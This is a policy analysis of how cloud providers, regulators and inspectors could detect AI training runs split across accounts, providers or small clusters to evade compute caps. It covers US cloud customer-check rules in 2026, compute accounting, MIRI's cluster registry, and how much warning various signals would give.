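A provider that looks at one contract at a time can miss a run spread over several accounts or companies. In finance, people who break up a large payment to stay below a reporting limit are "structuring" it. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could detect the AI equivalent. They consider pieces that run one after another, pieces that run side by side and exchange data, and training under the guise of other work. Their case depends on five assumptions:

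1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier run.
2. Providers can record the chips, duration, network traffic and power use of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers verify who their customers are.
4. Providers share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator, perhaps using code numbers instead of names.
5. Developers want a model within about 18 months, so a method that forced them to take three years or more would count as a success.

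The method sets thresholds for four quantities, which are total FLOP, FLOP per second, the speed of the network between machines, and the amount of data that separate jobs exchange. The provider first sorts jobs. Any job the customer declares as training counts as training. The provider compares other jobs with the first three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, a job above one or two as potentially training, and a job below all three as something else. If the legal limit is 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a sorting threshold of 10^24 for total FLOP, so that the provider also notices fairly small pieces of a larger run.

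Next, a program collects all of a customer's possible training jobs in each stretch of time. It adds up the jobs that follow one another, then the parallel jobs that exchange more data than the threshold, and then both kinds together. If the combined FLOP or the combined rate is too high, the program lists the customer for inspection.

A limit on the rate of computation gives earlier warning than a limit on the total. Seferis and Fist would set the rate limit low enough that a frontier run staying below it would take three to four years. For 10^26 FLOP in three years, the limit would be about 10^18 FLOP per second, which 3,000 H100s reach at 35% utilization. A renter with 184,000 H100s would reach about 60 times the limit as soon as training began, or at signing if the provider calculated the rate from the contract. Its total would not pass 10^26 FLOP until the 18th day of training.

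Seferis and Fist argue, without running experiments, that a disguise can add activity to a training job but can't remove the FLOP, speed and bandwidth that training needs. Splitting a run into consecutive pieces also leaves its rate of computation unchanged. Pieces that run at the same time must exchange updates, normally in enormous amounts. With a trillion-weight model and a step every 20 seconds, each of two sites would send the other about 780 petabytes in 90 days. Cutting this by a factor of 500 would still leave about 1.6 petabytes, sent at regular intervals.

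These arguments seem sound for a run split into a few large pieces at cooperative providers. Seferis and Fist acknowledge the main exception, which is training in which the pieces work almost independently. They thought this was unlikely to reach the frontier soon, partly because the experiments they cite used only four groups of eight GPUs and models of up to a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since far exceeded that size, so the traffic test is weaker than it was, though still useful for detecting a frontier-scale run.

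The assumption about providers is also out of date. Perhaps fewer than ten companies could host a whole frontier run, but a split run could use many of the 77 GPU clouds that SemiAnalysis reviewed in September 2026. Adding up the parts of a split run works only if the providers involved all recognize the same customer and share what they know. Seferis and Fist say this sharing is only partly in place and consider the obstacle political.

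False alarms may be the biggest practical problem. Renters other than OpenAI and Anthropic may hold about 5 million H100e, enough for up to 1,700 customers with 3,000 each. The rate test would flag even the many customers that only serve users. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because they expect only a few companies to be able to afford frontier training. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same reasoning would set the rate limit at around 30 H100s, or four standard machines, and the inspection list would include a large part of the cloud industry's AI customers.

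The thresholds would also have to fall as training methods improve. Post-training an existing open-weight model takes much less compute than training a new one, so a system designed to find large pretraining runs could miss post-training. Seferis and Fist discuss a related case, in which a user cheaply removes the safety training from such a model, and consider it a problem mainly with more capable future models.

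### Which checks the law requires in late 2026

The United States does not seem to have a general rule that makes cloud companies verify every large customer or report large training orders. It came close in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. The companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. ("IaaS", or infrastructure as a service, is the legal term for renting out computers.) AGORA's database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The executive order behind Heim and colleagues' case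 study lapsed in January 2025.

The strongest check in force is the November 2026 export rule on remote access, which requires foreign providers to find out whether a large customer has a parent in an embargoed country. The rule doesn't require them to report large orders from anyone else. The reporting duty that Morrison Foerster describes covers shipments of chips to US-based companies in the five restricted countries, not what anyone trains on the chips.

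Other checks come through individual licenses. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes how the Trump administration has attached customer checks to particular export deals, including some in the Middle East, instead of applying them everywhere. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires buyers of certain chips sold to China to have "rigorous" procedures for identifying customers and keeping unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. These conditions bind only the data centers that agreed to them, so they may not cover the one a renter is using.

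Some laws put duties on developers instead. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. Its penalties go up to $1 million, less than 0.1% of the rent for a frontier run. These laws may work well for companies that intend to comply, but a developer secretly breaking a cap is unlikely to report itself.

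So an American laboratory or startup could order 184,000 H100e from an American provider without triggering any of these checks before training.

Insiders could fill some of the gap. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report violations of chip export law. Rahman suggests a parallel program for illegal training runs. The model is the Securities and Exchange Commission's reward scheme for tips about financial fraud, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty.

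### What verification studies propose for rented chips

Under an international cap, assessors would not have to rely on providers' goodwill. Baker and colleagues propose that each country declare its large clusters and each data center declare its large users and how much compute they use. Inspectors would then check that nothing had been omitted, that the declared jobs were genuine, and that no large, undeclared collections of chips existed. A new tenant would show up in the next declaration, or as a gap between the declared work and what the chips could have done.

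Baker and colleagues suggest six largely independent ways of checking. The three technical ones are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. Power readings are more informative to inspectors than to an outsider, because inspectors can compare them with the amount of work a tenant declares. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The technical methods still need substantial development before they could withstand a determined cheat, whereas the others need relatively little preparation. Inspectors would therefore depend mostly on human sources to detect a surge in the next year or two.

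Scher and Thiergart also propose compute accounting, in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. The lower the cap on training compute, the more chip-hours must be explained. Colossus 1, with 276,000 H100e, has about 200 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 80 million at 35% utilization, so explaining a little over 60% of the site's chip-hours would rule one out within that month. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 800,000 chip-hours, or 0.4% of the total, so inspectors would have to account for almost every chip-hour.

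Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how much data can leave a group of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections and a very slow connection to everything else. It could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing customers' code. A provider could make such limits the default for inference rentals, so that a customer wanting to train would have to ask for them to be lifted. Such a request seems a useful warning, although inspectors would have to confirm that the limits stayed in place.

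Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. They warn that inspectors may need to monitor fairly small sites, because advances in training methods could let groups of around 5,000 chips work together on one training run. Most of their methods would take years of research, but they say physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology.

### A registry of clusters above 16 H100s

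The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has since looked for gaps in its draft rule on registering clusters above 16 H100e. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines whether somebody could train a dangerous model on many clusters that each stay below the limit.

The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the machines have more than 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth between them, or if they work together over a network. MIRI chose 25 gigabits because it is slower than the connections in AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center. Training across many small clusters was therefore already illegal under the draft, but it was hard to prove because the owner of any one cluster could deny being part of a larger run.

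MIRI's remedy is to add a memory limit. A cluster would need registration if it had more computing power than 16 H100s or more than their 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so the original limit allowed small clusters to hold large models. Rahman calculates that the memory limit cuts the largest model an unregistered cluster could hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

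The April 2026 post says that this change "nearly doubles" an evader's cost and requires five times as many clusters. Rahman's paper, published the following month, also gives a factor of five for clusters but estimates that the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model rises by only about 50%. The lower figure is safer because it refers to a stated model size and has a published method. Both figures come from a simulation based on experiments with up to 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion parameters. For the largest cases, Rahman extrapolates those results up to 300-fold in model size and 250-fold in the number of copies, so the true effect could be well above or below 50%.

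A 50% higher bill would not deter a government, or many companies. The need for five times as many clusters is probably a bigger obstacle, since each requires a site, equipment and people who might talk. MIRI estimates that a secret network for frontier training would take tens of thousands of clusters, with technicians visiting each of them. Rahman rates whistleblowing as highly effective against private groups but weak against states, which can intimidate their own staff. A chip registry that also verifies locations rates high against private groups and medium against states. The memory limit and short-notice inspections rate medium against both.

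Rahman gives monitoring by internet companies very low ratings. A small cluster can produce less traffic than an ordinary household connection carries, and most of it is encrypted. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also doubts that such monitoring would stop a competent adversary. Seferis and Fist's proposal is compatible with these doubts because they want to measure traffic inside the clouds, where the provider knows which customer is renting each machine, and they are concerned with much larger clusters.

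*The Closing Window* suggests lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters if the memory rule is not enough, though this would require more intrusive tracking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a more fundamental objection from Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would require unrealistic power over computers in general. The same paper warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade, which is a good reason not to design a permanent treaty around large clusters. This warning matters less for a rental surge in the near future, because a renter in a hurry wants large blocks of GPUs with fast connections, and those are the easiest to register.

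Most rentals would fall under the registry automatically. A standard machine with eight B200s counts as about 20 H100e, so renting even one would mean using a monitored site. The registry would therefore list the locations of nearly all the chips that a surge could use. To detect the surge, the monitors would also have to record who was using the chips.

Inspections without a tip would rarely catch a training run in time. Rahman points to the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia allowed each other at nuclear sites. If inspectors made 18 random visits a year to 60 large data centers, the chance of visiting a particular one during a 90-day run would be about 7%. The visits would be much more useful if inspectors chose sites based on provider records or whistleblower reports.

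### Whether a warning would leave time to act

The calendar places each signal on the earlier schedule for 184,000 H100e, in which the experienced laboratory starts training in week 6 and the newcomer in week 17. The last two columns show how many weeks remain before the model is finished.

| Signal | When it appears | Weeks left, experienced laboratory | Weeks left, newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contract records | Before week 1 | 18 | 35 |
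| On-demand chips sell out | Weeks 1–2 | 16–17 | 33–34 |
| Brokers mention a large buyer | Weeks 1–4 | 14–17 | 31–34 |
| Daily price indices rise | Weeks 1–4 | 14–17 | 31–34 |
| Displaced customers complain | Weeks 2–8 | 10–16 | 27–33 |
| Provider's power and traffic records look like training | Week 6 or 7 (newcomer: week 17 or 18) | 11–12 | 17–18 |
| Total passes 10^26 FLOP | Week 8 (newcomer: week 20) | 10 | 15 |
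| Provider's quarterly filing | Weeks 6–19 | 0–12 | 16–29 |
| Press report | Week 1 to never | 0–17 | 0–34 |
| Satellite images | Never | 0 | 0 |

An assessor who starts from a public signal still has to find the buyer, which uses up some of the remaining weeks. Suppose prices jump in week 4, and it takes four weeks to rule out a new model or a late chip delivery as the cause and identify the site. An experienced laboratory would then have ten weeks left. An assessor with the provider's records might finish the same investigation in days, and could begin before the first chip arrived.

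If the provider's government supports the cap, stopping the run is technically easy. Heim and colleagues call cutting off a customer's account "highly feasible" because cloud companies already do it routinely. A warning in week 10 would leave time for an order and perhaps a court hearing. Waiting is still risky, because the renter may have copied the latest checkpoint. Halfway through training, that checkpoint would contain about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP of work, half the compute used to train Grok 4.

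If the chips are in a country that supports the renter, nobody outside it can cut off the account, so a warning gives other governments time only for diplomacy, sanctions or their own preparations. Finke recommends four months' notice, or about 17 weeks. An experienced laboratory finishes in 18 weeks, so other governments would need to learn of the order almost as soon as it was placed. Gan's threshold is 6.9 months, or about 30 weeks. An experienced renter finishes too quickly to leave that much time, and a newcomer would leave it only if someone noticed the rental by week 5. Both figures are rough, but no combination of public signals reliably gives either amount of notice.

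A strict cap is even harder to protect. The cluster in the calendar would pass 10^24 FLOP in the first four or five hours of training. A smaller violation, using 1,100 H100e for a month, would not show up in prices or availability and would be too small for a filing. In these cases, only checks made before the provider hands over the chips could give a warning. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider withhold the chips until the customer proves that it has notified the government. At October 2026 prices, each day of delay for 184,000 H100e would leave about $12 million of computing unsold, so providers would probably resist. But a large cluster takes weeks to install and test anyway, and a regulator could review the order during that time.
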